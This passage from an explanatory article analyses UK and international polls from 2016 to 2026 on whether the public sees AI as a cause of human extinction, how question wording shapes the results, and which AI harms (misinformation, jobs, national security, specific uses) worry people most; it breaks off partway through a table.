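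By January 2022 AI had reached 7%. Climate change had gained 11 points and nuclear war five. Although Covid-19 had killed millions of people since the previous survey, pandemics had risen only from 27% to 30%, a change YouGov said was within the margin of error.

A few weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and YouGov repeated the question. The share choosing nuclear war rose from 43% to 61%. In an article published on 10 March 2022, YouGov reported that all the other causes were effectively unchanged, with AI still at 7%.

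This is a useful check on how strongly the dangers compete, because a surge in fear of nuclear war could push AI out of people's three choices. But many people chose fewer than three dangers, so they could add nuclear war without dropping anything. Too few people chose AI for its share to fall far, either. If every new vote for nuclear war had replaced another choice at random, AI would have lost less than one percentage point, which a poll of this size could not detect.

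The large rise came in 2023. On 30 May that year the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI researchers and company heads signed it. YouGov began a new round of interviews the next day. YouGov (2023) reported that 17% now chose AI, 10 points more than in February 2022, and that no other cause had gained support in those 15 months. Nuclear war was still far ahead on 55%, followed by climate change on 38%, pandemics on 29% and asteroids on 20%. AI shared fifth place with the bees dying out.

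### Could the rises be due to chance?

The margin of error on the difference between two polls depends on both results and both sample sizes:

margin of error on the difference = 1.96 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

Here p₁ and n₁ are the share choosing AI and the sample size in the earlier poll, and p₂ and n₂ are those for the later one. The sample sizes for 2016 and 2023 appear in British Religion in Numbers, an online catalogue of surveys that presumably includes these because "a religious apocalypse" was on the list. Field's *Anticipated timing of human extinction and its likely causes* gives 1,581 adults for 11–12 September 2016, and his *Likelihood of various human extinction events and the need for government contingency plans against them* gives 2,076 for 31 May to 1 June 2023. For 2022 the calculation can use the January sample of 1,747, in which the share choosing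 AI was also 7%.

| Change | Rise | Margin of error on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to January 2022 (5% to 7%) | 2 points | 1.6 points |
| January 2022 to 2023 (7% to 17%) | 10 points | 2.0 points |

The first rise is borderline. Two points is more than the 1.6-point margin, but YouGov rounds its results to whole numbers, so the unrounded shares could have been as close as 5.4% and 6.5%, a gap of 1.1 points, within the margin. If weighting reduced each sample to the precision of one three-quarters as large, the margin would grow to about 1.9 points. The share of people choosing AI probably did rise a little between 2016 and 2022, but these two polls aren't enough to establish it.

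Chance cannot plausibly explain the second rise, which is about five times the margin. Even if the rise before rounding was only nine points and weighting halved the precision of both samples, it would still be more than three times the margin. These calculations treat YouGov's opt-in samples as random, but YouGov used its own online panel each time, so any constant bias in the panel would largely cancel out in comparisons between years.

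If the rise in the percentage choosing AI was real, it happened at least partly because people had become more inclined to see AI as a possible cause of extinction. Freed-up choices may also have contributed. Between the post-invasion poll and the 2023 poll, nuclear war fell from 61% to 55% and climate change from 41% to 38%, so some people had a spare choice they could give to AI. But spare choices can't explain the whole rise, because in January 2022, when only 43% chose nuclear war, only 7% chose AI.

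YouGov conducted its interviews while the Center for AI Safety's warning was in the news and ChatGPT had been available for six months. The poll therefore can't show whether the change in worry about AI was a lasting response to new technology or a brief reaction to a headline. The reaction to the invasion of Ukraine shows that news can move answers on this list by 18 points within weeks.

### More people chose AI, but no more expected extinction

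The share of people who expected humanity to end soon did not rise over the same period. In 2022, 9% thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime, and 79% thought it unlikely. The share who thought it likely stayed between 9% and 11% in YouGov's 2023 poll.

These findings are compatible because the list question measures which causes people think are most likely, not how likely they think extinction is. Someone who expects humanity to last millions of years can still choose AI as one of the most likely causes of its extinction. In the January 2022 poll, 23% of respondents said they didn't think humans would ever die out, yet 86% of all respondents picked at least one cause. These add up to 109%, so at least 9% of respondents gave both answers.

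People had become a little more pessimistic about humanity's future before the share choosing AI jumped. YouGov found that between 2016 and January 2022, the share who thought humans would never die out fell from 30% to 23%, while the share expecting extinction within 500 years rose from 10% to 15%. The share choosing AI barely changed in those years, so AI was probably not the cause of the growing pessimism.

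### Should the government have a plan?

YouGov's questions about contingency plans produced different results for the same dangers. People answered separately for each threat, so they could support planning for as many as they liked.

| Threat | Likely cause: 2016 | Jan 2022 | 2023 | Wanted plans: 2016 | Jan 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 55% | 76% | 79% | 88% |
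| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 38% | 75% | 81% | 82% |
| A pandemic | 27% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 84% | 87% |
| Robots or AI | 5% | 7% | 17% | 27% | 43% | 64% |

Support for government planning against AI and pandemics has risen more than the share of people who think either might end humanity. In 2016 only about a quarter of people thought the government should be preparing for threats from robots or AI. By January 2022 that figure had risen by 16 points, the largest change for any threat on the list, while the share choosing AI as a likely cause of extinction had risen by only two points. Covid-19 hardly altered the share who thought a pandemic might end humanity, but support for planning rose by 11 points.

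By 2023, 64% wanted plans for AI, about the same as for volcanoes and tsunamis (64%) and asteroids (62%), but well below the figures for nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Since January 2022, support for planning had also risen by five points for asteroids, three for volcanoes and tsunamis, and one for climate change. A general increase in support for planning might therefore explain a few points of AI's 21-point rise, but not most of it.

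People can want a plan for a danger without expecting it to wipe out humanity. In 2022, 72% wanted plans for the bees dying out, although only 16% considered it a likely cause of human extinction. Losing the bees would damage farming even if humanity survived. Some of the 64% may likewise have wanted the government to prepare for cyberattacks or job losses. A few people will also support a plan for almost any danger, since 15% thought the government should be preparing for an alien invasion.

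### The 2025 poll

YouGov put the list to 2,225 adults again on 20–21 January 2025 (Field, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*). The results appear on YouGov's *Nuclear weapons* topic page under the title "Likely Cause of Human Extinction". The coverage came mainly from campaigners against nuclear weapons, who wrote about the nuclear result.

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) reported in *A wake up call for the world* that 62% of the public chose nuclear war, up 19 points since 2022. That rise is measured from a poll in January 2022, before the invasion of Ukraine, and is only one point if measured from the poll taken just after the invasion. Shawcroft's article for CND's London branch, *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, rounded the figure up to "two thirds" and confirmed that people could still choose up to three threats.

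Neither article gives AI's share, so the 17% from 2023 is the latest known figure. AI's share did not necessarily fall when nuclear war's rose. The two did not move in opposite directions in 2022, and both could have gained while climate change or asteroids lost share.

### When people have to think of AI themselves

In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list to choose from. They estimated that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% cosmic events such as asteroids, 10% natural disasters and 9% AI.

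For a random sample of this size, the margin of error on AI's 9% would be about 1.5 points, or a little more after weighting. The survey therefore can't show whether AI or natural disasters ranked higher, but both were far behind asteroids.

Elsey and Moss put answers that mentioned technology in general, but not robots or AI, in a separate category. Someone who wrote only "technology taking over" could well have had AI in mind, but their answer would not count towards the 9%.

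Elsey and Moss described GPT-4o-mini's sorting of the answers as very good but had not formally tested its accuracy, so a person checked every answer. The program's ratings made this much faster than sorting the answers from scratch, because the checker could order them by category and confidence.

The researchers also weighted the results, but acknowledged that people who sign up for online studies may still differ from everybody else, so the true uncertainty was greater than their calculated margins of error.

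The ranking also depended on how answers were grouped. Climate change was the largest single category, but nuclear weapons combined with other kinds of war and mass violence came to 75%, ahead of 65% for climate change and other environmental problems together. AI would stay near the bottom either way.

Respondents filled in more of their choices than YouGov's did, with about 90% giving exactly three usable answers. This helps to explain why climate change reached 58%, compared with 38% on YouGov's 2023 list. Despite the extra answers, AI had only about half the share it had on YouGov's list. Elsey and Moss suggested that people may find the danger from AI plausible only once somebody mentions it, or that they may think of it but worry about looking silly if they write it down.

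Researchers had found a similar result abroad. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, had asked Americans and Dutch people to name their top three possible causes of human extinction by 2100, also without giving them a list. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch mentioned AI.

### Rating each danger separately

Rating scales let respondents score each danger separately, so someone who gives nuclear war a high score can score AI just as highly. The nearest known British example of a list of "potential dangers" that includes advanced AI comes from the surveys that Dupont reported for Public First. Most of these took place in August and September 2023, each with about 2,000 UK adults.

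Public First asked people to score potential dangers from 0 to 10, and they rated a highly advanced AI coming into conflict with humans distinctly higher than an asteroid strike. A few months earlier, YouGov had asked people to choose the likeliest causes of human extinction from a list, and slightly more chose asteroids (20%) than AI (17%). The difference in the questions is a likelier explanation for the different rankings than a shift in opinion over the summer. YouGov didn't specify a period, which makes an asteroid strike a more plausible answer, and Public First's respondents could rate something as dangerous without deciding whether it would kill every human being.

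Dupont also asked how dangerous various technologies would be if they existed. People rated an autonomous military drone as the most dangerous, and they saw a superintelligent AI as a clear danger too. They also recognised that a time machine could be dangerous, though only 17% thought one was possible. A high danger score for superintelligence therefore doesn't show that people expect anyone to build it, although 65% did think that an AI much smarter than humans was possible.

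For comparison, Dupont asked about existing technologies. Of the people polled, 68% called nuclear weapons "very dangerous", compared with 31% for nuclear power, 16% for social media and 3% for 4G mobile networks. Dupont considered nuclear power the closest match to advanced AI. Another 27% called nuclear power somewhat dangerous, so a majority saw at least some danger in it.

In the same research, people chose three issues that politicians should do more about. Only 4% picked the regulation of new technologies such as AI, compared with 50% for NHS waiting lists, 44% for energy bills and 28% for the level of immigration. Dupont argued that this sets too high a bar, since scientific progress and racism in society scored about as low. People can care a good deal about an issue and still prefer that politicians spend their time on hospital waiting lists.

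## How many people think AI could destroy humanity when asked directly?

The share ranges from about a fifth to nearly two-thirds, depending on the wording, even when pollsters ask about AI alone rather than alongside other dangers. In September 2026, nearly two-thirds of UK adults told Public First that there was at least a "moderate" risk of AI destroying humanity. In another British poll, reported in the press in October, 19% called AI a threat to humanity.

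| Poll | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, 8–14 March 2023 | 2,003 UK adults | How likely is an advanced AI to cause extinction within 100 years? | 21% gave a chance of 10% or more |
| Public First, published October 2023 | UK adults | How safe or dangerous would an AI at least as intelligent as a human be? | 70% dangerous |
| Public First, published June 2024 | UK adults | How likely is a superintelligence to cause extinction within 100 years? | 24% gave a chance above 10% |
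| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | Over 2,000 UK adults | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | Nearly two-thirds at least "moderate" |
| Censuswide, reported October 2026 | 2,000 British adults | What do you think of AI and AI agents? | 19% "threat to humanity" |

### Possibility, probability and worry

Pollsters sometimes ask whether a disaster is possible, sometimes how probable it is, and sometimes how people feel about it. Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone could call the danger real but unlikely and still worry about it a great deal. A pollster who asked only one of these questions might count this person as alarmed or as a sceptic, depending on the question.

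Probability questions are easiest to interpret when the answers have numbers attached. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, surveyed Americans using the questionnaire in its *Appendix B*, which has a scale from "very unlikely" (less than a 5% chance) to "very likely" (more than 95%), plus "I don't know". It asked separately how much damage each event would do, which helps stop people confusing how likely an event is with how bad it would be.

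Without numbers, the same belief can be given very different labels. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, holds a similar view. He put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. GovAI's scale labels chances from 5% to 20% "unlikely", but Dupont and colleagues called a chance of at least 10% "significant" when they described their March 2023 results. If a scale offers only words such as "moderate risk" and "significant risk", it is unclear which someone who believes the chance is 10% would choose.

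Worry is even harder to convert into a probability, because it also depends on how much people stand to lose. People can worry about something they think is unlikely, just as most homeowners insure against fire without expecting one.

### When did people expect human-level AI?

To judge the danger over a given period, people also have to guess when the technology will arrive. In March 2023, the median respondent to Public First's poll expected human-level AI in the 2030s. By the end of that decade, 49% expected it to exist, presumably including the 21% who thought it already did. Dupont and colleagues reported almost the same result when Public First asked again in 2024, with 47% expecting it by the end of the 2030s and 20% thinking it already existed.

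The public expected human-level AI much sooner than experts did. Dupont and colleagues cited a survey of AI experts whose median forecast was 2059. Only 13% of the public thought an AI could never be as smart as a human.

These dates are rough. Dupont noted that people are bad at giving consistent timelines for events they have never experienced, and that even experts' forecasts change with how the question is framed. His own results differed widely depending on whether he used a list or a direct question.

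Most people also didn't think AI would stop improving once it matched humans. Dupont asked how far it might develop in the fifty years after reaching human level, and the only level a majority thought unlikely was 1,000 times the intelligence of the average person. In the 2024 poll, 39% expected an AI ten times as intelligent as a human by the end of the 2040s, although the main text of the report gives this figure as around half.

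A respondent who expected human-level AI in the 2030s and then judged the next hundred years was thinking about more than eighty years of living with it.

### How dangerous did it seem in 2023?

In the March 2023 poll, around half of those who gave an opinion put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a hundred years below 1%, so the median estimate was about 1%. Of the whole sample, about four in ten put the chance below 1%, two in ten put it at 10% or more, and slightly fewer than two in ten chose a figure in between. The rest gave no opinion.

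Of those who considered extinction very unlikely, only 12% thought nobody would develop advanced AI in the next hundred years, while 61% believed that something else was more likely to destroy human civilisation. That belief doesn't fully explain why someone would give AI such a low probability, because AI could be a serious danger even if nuclear war were a greater one.

Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. In the same poll, 32% thought advanced AI would make us safer and 18% thought it would make us less safe. Yet 21% gave AI at least a one in ten chance of causing human extinction, so some of them did not say it would make us less safe. They could argue that AI would prevent even greater dangers, but it seems more likely that they answered the questions separately without comparing their answers.

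Later that year, Public First asked a question without numbers. It told people to suppose that AIs "at least as intelligent as a human" arrived in the next few decades, then asked, "How safe or dangerous, if at all, do you think this would be?" Seventy percent considered it dangerous. This is compatible with the 21% from March because Public First now told respondents to assume that the technology would exist, named no particular harm and set no limit on when the harm might occur. People could answer "dangerous" whether they feared mass unemployment or extinction.

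Dupont also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. They were far more likely to mention the dangers of greater intelligence than unemployment or fairness. Several thought a clever machine would see humans as a threat or an obstacle, others worried about the people who would control it, and at least four of the published answers mentioned the *Terminator* films. The question had just asked people to imagine a machine as intelligent as a human, which made intelligence an obvious thing to write about. So although Dupont described these answers as unprompted, they are weaker evidence of what people worry about in everyday life.

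Dupont asked everyone who scored the danger from advanced AI below 5 out of 10 to explain why, and used a language model to sort the replies. The most common reply was that they weren't sure or were following a gut feeling. Many trusted that humans would stay superior, that developers could build in safety controls, or that somebody could switch the machine off. Only about 20% thought that advanced AI was impossible or very far away, and fewer than 1% argued that it would be good by default.

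Dupont suggested that these people might see more danger if they learned why it is difficult to build a reliable off switch. He may be right, but opinions based on a gut feeling could also shift the other way, for instance if people heard from a researcher who thought the problem was solvable.

He then described possible warning signs to test what might make people more worried in future. These included an AI that could plan over long periods, one that invented technologies faster than humans, robots with human dexterity, and attacks by autonomous weapons. Respondents thought open aggression was the least likely of these. They said such signs would make them considerably more worried, although people are not always good at predicting their own reactions.

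In the same research, 48% of respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, 12% disagreed, and 40% took neither side. These figures don't show how large people thought the risk was. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 0.1% could still want governments to reduce it, since the loss would be so great. The statement also mentions pandemics and nuclear war as comparable priorities, which may have led people to take AI more seriously.

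### What did people think of superintelligence in 2024?

In its 2024 survey, Public First asked more about machines far beyond human ability. The UK results came out in June 2024 as a report with a foreword by a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, and again in July on Dupont and colleagues' website. A few figures differ between the two versions. For example, the share of people optimistic about technology's effects is 56% in one and 53% in the other. The interviews took place before the government called the general election in May.

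21% thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, while 51% called it a bad idea and 60% called it dangerous. If nobody called it both good and bad, 28% called it neither. At least 9% thought it was dangerous but did not call it a bad idea, so some may accept danger for the sake of the benefits.

Of the respondents, 40% said they had not known that leading AI laboratories aim to build a superintelligence, so their views, though perhaps sincere, were formed quickly. A poll taken after a long public debate could find stronger opposition, or more support if people heard a lot about possible medical advances.

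The survey also asked what would happen if developers built a superintelligence within thirty years. Among respondents, 38% thought it likely that the superintelligence would actively try to destroy human civilisation, and 70% expected it to help create new weapons. 27% expected radically faster economic growth, and 16% expected an end to war.

Fewer people, 24%, believed there was a greater than 10% chance of a superintelligence causing human extinction in the next 100 years. At first sight this is odd, because "likely" usually means more than a 10% chance. But the 38% were answering about a world in which a superintelligence already existed, and about what it would try to do. For extinction to happen, someone must first build the machine, it must want to destroy us, and it must succeed. Suppose a person gives these steps chances of 50%, 60% and 20%, each assuming that the earlier ones have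 happened. The chance of all three is:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6%

This person would call an attempt to destroy civilisation likely, yet put the chance of extinction below 10%.

Public First also asked about other causes of extinction on the same scale. The 24% for AI was ten points higher than the figure for an asteroid and ten points lower than the figure for climate change, which implies about 14% and 34%. The true chance of an asteroid causing extinction this century is around 1 in 100,000 or less, so the 14% who put it above 10% were badly mistaken or chose a high number without much thought. Some of the 24% probably did the same for AI. Subtracting the 14% from the 24% would be too crude, because the two groups may not contain the same people, but the comparison suggests that a good number of high estimates come from people who find probabilities difficult.

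The 2023 and 2024 results are also hard to compare directly. The 2023 question was about "an advanced AI", while the 2024 question was about a superintelligence. The 2023 figure of 21% includes anyone who answered exactly 10%.

### The questions of September 2026

In *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), YouGov asked the British public on 10 September whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". People inside AI companies were giving prominent warnings that month. No news outlet appears to have reported the result, which YouGov posts on its website with the results of its other daily questions.

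The question defines the outcome strictly, since "ending all human life" means no survivors, but it is much vaguer about likelihood. One person might call a 1% chance "realistic", while another might use the word only for something they expected to happen. The answers therefore show whether people take the possibility seriously, but not how probable they think it is.

YouGov asked Americans a different question: whether they were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Although YouGov asked both questions, the results can't show which country is more worried, because Britons were asked how realistic they thought the threat was, not whether it concerned them.

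From 13 to 15 September, a few days after YouGov's British question, Public First polled more than 2,000 adults in each of the UK, the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Spain for the news organisation Politico. People rated the risk that AI would "destroy humanity", with answers that included "almost certain", "significant" and "moderate". Depending on the country, 55% to 65% chose "moderate" or higher, and 22% to 33% thought the risk was very low or didn't exist. Roughly one person in eight gave neither kind of answer, and most of them presumably had no opinion.

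The UK was near the top of the range. According to To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), a Greek news report on the poll, nearly two-thirds of adults in the UK, the United States, France and Canada saw at least a moderate risk. The US figure was 63% and no country exceeded 65%, so the UK figure was probably in the low to mid sixties.

The word "risk" can mean a probability, but people also use it for the amount of harm something might do. Destroying humanity would be an extreme harm, so "moderate risk" most sensibly means a middling probability. But some people answer online surveys quickly, and may have used the phrase to express a general feeling that AI is somewhat harmful. The press reports also give no time frame for the risk.

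### How "moderate risk" produces a majority

A headline figure from the American results depends heavily on which answers it combines. The poll's US sample was 2,064 adults, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the share who chose each of the higher categories.

| Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Share of Americans | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant | 20% | 37% |
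| Moderate | 26% | 63% |
| Lower, none or don't know | 37% | 100% |

Among Americans, 37% thought the risk was significant or worse. Wider support for a majority depends on including the 26% who chose "moderate", which brings the total to 63%. Those 26 points are about twelve times the margin of error on the 63%, which would be about 2 points for a random sample of this size.

In the same table, "moderate" and every answer below it, including "don't know", also add up to 63%. A journalist could just as accurately have reported in the headline that 63% of Americans did not see a significant risk of AI destroying humanity.

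Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* gave the 63% alongside the two higher categories, so readers could see what it contained. Other reports lost some of the meaning. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quoted Politico's description of the 63% as people who saw a "real possibility" of AI destroying humanity. That wording replaces a rating of how great the risk is with a claim that it exists, and some people who thought the risk was very low might also have agreed with that claim. In its summary line, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) stated that about two-thirds of respondents warned of moderate risk. Readers could easily think that two-thirds had chosen "moderate", when only 26% had.

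Combining the categories is defensible, because anyone who believes there is a moderate chance of everyone dying has good reason to be worried. But "moderate" is also an easy answer for people who have no clear view and don't want to seem dismissive or hysterical. And if the next option down was "very low", people who thought the risk was fairly low had to overstate or understate it.

In Britain, too, whether there is a majority probably depends on whether "moderate" answers are counted. An average of 26% chose "moderate" across the six countries. If the British share was similar, leaving it out would reduce the UK result from nearly two-thirds to a little over a third. Britons may also have been less likely than Americans to think destruction almost certain. Of the Americans, 17% gave that answer, compared with a six-country average of 12%, so the other five countries must have averaged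 about 11%. Public First's tables would give the exact British figures.

At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about worry and reported an even higher American figure, with 73% concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Within a few weeks, polls had produced figures of 37%, 63% and 73% for what many readers would take to be the same belief.

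### Why did another poll find only 19%?

The polling firm Censuswide asked 2,000 British adults about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* reports that 84% would give AI at most moderate access to their lives and that 19% considered AI a "threat to humanity". TechRadar took the second figure as a sign that people in Britain are not scared of AI, but only 9% told Censuswide that they weren't worried about it at all.

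The gap between 19% and nearly two-thirds is far too large to be due to chance, and opinion is unlikely to have changed so much in a few weeks. The polls' different formats are a better explanation. TechRadar doesn't quote the question, but it reports the 19% alongside other worries, such as the 14% who were concerned about AI getting them into legal trouble. This suggests that people ticked statements on a list. If so, anyone who didn't tick the box was counted as not seeing a threat, including people who thought there was a moderate risk but were more concerned about an agent spending their money. In Politico's poll, everyone who gave an opinion had to rate the risk to humanity, and the majority included those who rated it "moderate".

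The survey's subject may also have lowered the 19% figure. Questions about letting software book a holiday or pay a bill encourage people to think about small, practical problems, and human survival may have seemed out of place among them. If people chose from a list of worries, the 19% is more comparable to the 17% who picked AI from YouGov's 2023 list of likely causes of extinction than to the answers to a direct question.

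## Which dangers of AI worry people most?

People in Britain are more likely to associate AI with jobs and everyday life than with human survival. In autumn 2023, YouGov asked people what they first thought about when AI came up. Half said its impact on everyday life, such as jobs and society, and 18% said the risks to humanity's survival (*Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*). The UK was hosting its AI Safety Summit that week, and the news was full of warnings about human extinction.

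The split had been almost the same in May, at 52% and 17%, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). By coincidence, 17% was also the share who picked AI from YouGov's 2023 list of likely causes of extinction.

The first-thought question allowed only one answer, so if someone thought first of their job and then of a machine takeover, YouGov counted them only under jobs. The question also compared a narrow category with a broad one, "everyday life", which covers hopes as well as fears and nearly anything AI might do short of threatening human survival.

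People's first thoughts about AI are also a poor measure of how much they worry. When YouGov asked UK adults directly about the danger in December 2025, 75% said they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity.

### False information, privacy and crime

In 2023, the ONS, the UK's national statistics office, asked about AI's negative impacts. Of those asked, 72% cited the use of personal data without consent, 68% cited difficulty in telling whether news is fake, and 60% cited a greater chance of cyber crime.

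The research firm Verian published a fuller comparison in its *Polling Methodological Note* (2026). In December 2025 it asked 1,427 adults in Great Britain, from a panel recruited at randomly chosen addresses, to rate eight concerns on the same scale. The right-hand column below comes from Verian's weighted counts.

| Concern | Very concerned | Very or fairly concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI spreading misinformation | 46% | 74% |
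| People using AI irresponsibly | 40% | 75% |
| AI replacing human judgment in critical decisions | 40% | 72% |
| Companies using AI to replace workers | 38% | 68% |
| People becoming dependent on AI | 38% | 71% |
| Their own ability to spot AI-generated content | 22% | 59% |
| The accuracy of AI's results | 21% | 61% |
| Whether AI's recommendations are fair | 17% | 54% |

More people were very concerned about misinformation than about any other danger Verian asked about, and its eight-point lead over job losses is too large to be due to chance. The four concerns below it are too close together to rank. Verian did not ask these questions of the 10% of respondents who had never heard of tools such as ChatGPT, but it included them when calculating the percentages. Among people who had heard of the tools, 51% were very concerned about misinformation.

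Verian did not ask about human survival. The nearest comparison is YouGov's question from the same month, to which 29% said they were very concerned about a threat to humanity and 45% somewhat concerned. Their combined share is about the same as for misinformation, but far fewer people felt strongly. The comparison is rough because YouGov used an opt-in panel and asked about something that might happen "eventually".

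Many people also say they have already encountered some of these dangers. In late 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute asked people about online harms that AI might have helped to create. 61% said they had come across false information, 58% financial fraud or scams, and 58% deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos). For each kind of harm, at least a fifth were unsure whether AI had been involved, so some of the scams probably didn't involve AI.

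Encountering a harm from AI doesn't necessarily make people see the technology mainly as a risk. In the same survey, 85% of people aged 18 to 24 said they had seen deepfakes, but in a 2025 poll described below, only 16% of those aged 16 to 24 saw AI mainly as a risk.

### Jobs

Worry about jobs is widespread, but people worry more about the economy than about their own work. In April 2026 the polling firm Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK residents aged 16 and over for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Of these, 69% were worried about "the economic impact of job losses caused by AI", including 28% who were very worried. The wording implies that AI will cause job losses, which may have raised the figure a little.

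The researchers also asked which of two statements was closer to people's views. Most (57%) chose "AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment", 17% thought AI would create at least as many jobs as it eliminated, and 26% didn't know. Neither statement fits someone who expects a modest net loss of jobs, so some of the 57% may have held that view and picked the nearest option.

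A question about civil unrest gave people more room:

| View | Share of the public |
|---|---|
| AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest | 22% |
| AI will eliminate jobs, but not fast enough to cause unrest | 31% |
| New jobs will appear fast enough for society to adapt | 16% |
| Don't know | 31% |

About one in five therefore expected unrest. Among those who gave an opinion, the figure was nearly one in three.

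King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that 69% of workers worried about AI's economic impact, but only 38% worried that it would replace them in their own job. Half of parents with children under 30 worried about what AI would do to their children's careers.

Earlier polls found a similar gap between how people saw the risk to jobs in general and the risk to their own. In a 2024 Public First poll, 66% of UK adults said AI was likely to increase unemployment, according to *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), a press release from the American technology think tank ITIF. But in the 2023 ONS survey, only 32% of people in work said AI could put their own job at risk.

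For most workers, mass unemployment caused by AI is a prediction about the future, as extinction is, and one they expect to affect other people more than themselves. These poll answers therefore weaken the contrast commentators often draw between jobs as a concrete worry and extinction as a speculative one.

### National security

Ipsos interviewed 3,727 people aged 16 and over from its probability panel between 30 May and 4 June 2025 for the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank founded by the former prime minister. It asked whether they saw AI as more of a risk or more of an opportunity in several areas. According to Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI*, 59% saw it as more of a risk for national security, 45% for society and 39% for the economy. The margin of error is about 1.6 points, which is too small to change the order.

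National security may have come first partly because the question asked people to weigh risk against opportunity. People can easily imagine AI making the economy richer, and 20% saw it mainly as an economic opportunity, but its benefits to national security are less obvious. Someone equally worried about both areas could therefore call AI a risk only to security.

"National security" could also mean many things, including cyberattacks, foreign propaganda, autonomous weapons and losing control of a powerful system. Some people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI probably expressed that fear under this item, since the published results include no separate item on human survival.

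The think tank that commissioned the poll wants the UK to adopt AI faster. Its report on the poll, *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025), treats the public's lack of trust as an obstacle. The results were therefore unwelcome to the think tank, so it is less likely to have slanted the questions to produce them.

Gilbert and Zandermann also found that people who use AI tend to see less danger in it. Among people in work, 56% of those who had not used generative AI in the past year saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work every week. Using AI may reassure people, or those who distrust it may avoid it. Gilbert and Zandermann acknowledge that the poll can't separate the two explanations.

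### Why some surveys ask about particular uses

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute have twice surveyed the public about specific uses of AI, first in the winter of 2022–23 and again in October and November 2024. They argue that most research treats AI as a single thing, although the same person may welcome a program that finds tumours and object to one that decides who receives benefits. An overall opinion of AI does little to help a government decide what to do about either.

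In the second survey, people said how beneficial they thought each of eight uses was and, separately, how much it concerned them. They then ticked as many specific concerns as they liked from a list for each use. These are the six uses for which the institutes' main text gives both overall figures:

| Use of AI | Beneficial | Concerning | Most common specific concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% | Unreliability (69%) |
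| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% | Loss of human interaction (68%) |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare | 47% | 59% | Overreliance on technology (60%) |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% | Loss of human interaction (82%) |
| Large language models such as ChatGPT | 63% | 47% | Weaker problem-solving and critical thinking (66%) |
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% | Overreliance on technology (57%) |

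Only 39% of respondents were concerned overall about the police using facial recognition, but 57% ticked overreliance on the technology as a concern and 54% ticked false accusations. Many people evidently saw what might go wrong without being very troubled by it, so polls that ask people to tick dangers on a list may overstate worry.

The institutes subtracted each person's concern score from their benefit score, giving a result between −3 and +3. If the four answers are scored from 0 to 3, as that range implies, someone who finds driverless cars fairly beneficial (2) but very concerning (3) scores −1. Facial recognition averaged +1.17 and mental health chatbots averaged −0.56.

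A further analysis of the same survey supports asking about named uses of AI. In *BSA 42*, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) compared people with authoritarian views, who tend to favour order and obedience, with people with libertarian views. The authoritarian group scored facial recognition far higher (1.6 against 0.7) but driverless cars lower (−0.9 against −0.4). Differences like these could partly cancel out in a question about AI in general, making the two groups look more alike than they are.

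Concern rose for all six uses that appeared in both surveys. For welfare assessments it went from 44% to 59%, while views of the benefits stayed about the same for most uses. The first survey covered Great Britain and the second the whole UK, and the second deliberately included extra people from some groups before weighting. The institutes therefore call the comparison indicative rather than conclusive, although a rise of 15 points is far too large to be due to chance alone. Their report is inconsistent about which uses had concerns that outweighed their benefits in the first survey. Its summary lists only driverless cars, but a later passage adds welfare assessments.

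None of the eight uses involves a system more capable than people, so the surveys can't show whether people worry more about a welfare algorithm than about extinction.

### What people told an AI interviewer

YouGov tried a more open approach in April 2026, when it used an AI program to interview members of its UK panel. The program asked them what they would want to tell the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. It then chose follow-up questions to suit each person's answers, up to a limit of 12 questions. YouGov completed 1,263 interviews between 15 and 30 April.

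The company's software also sorted what people said into 14 themes and described each one, and human analysts added commentary. One interview could count towards several themes.

| Theme | Share of people who raised it |
|---|---|
| Everyday help and productivity | 53% |
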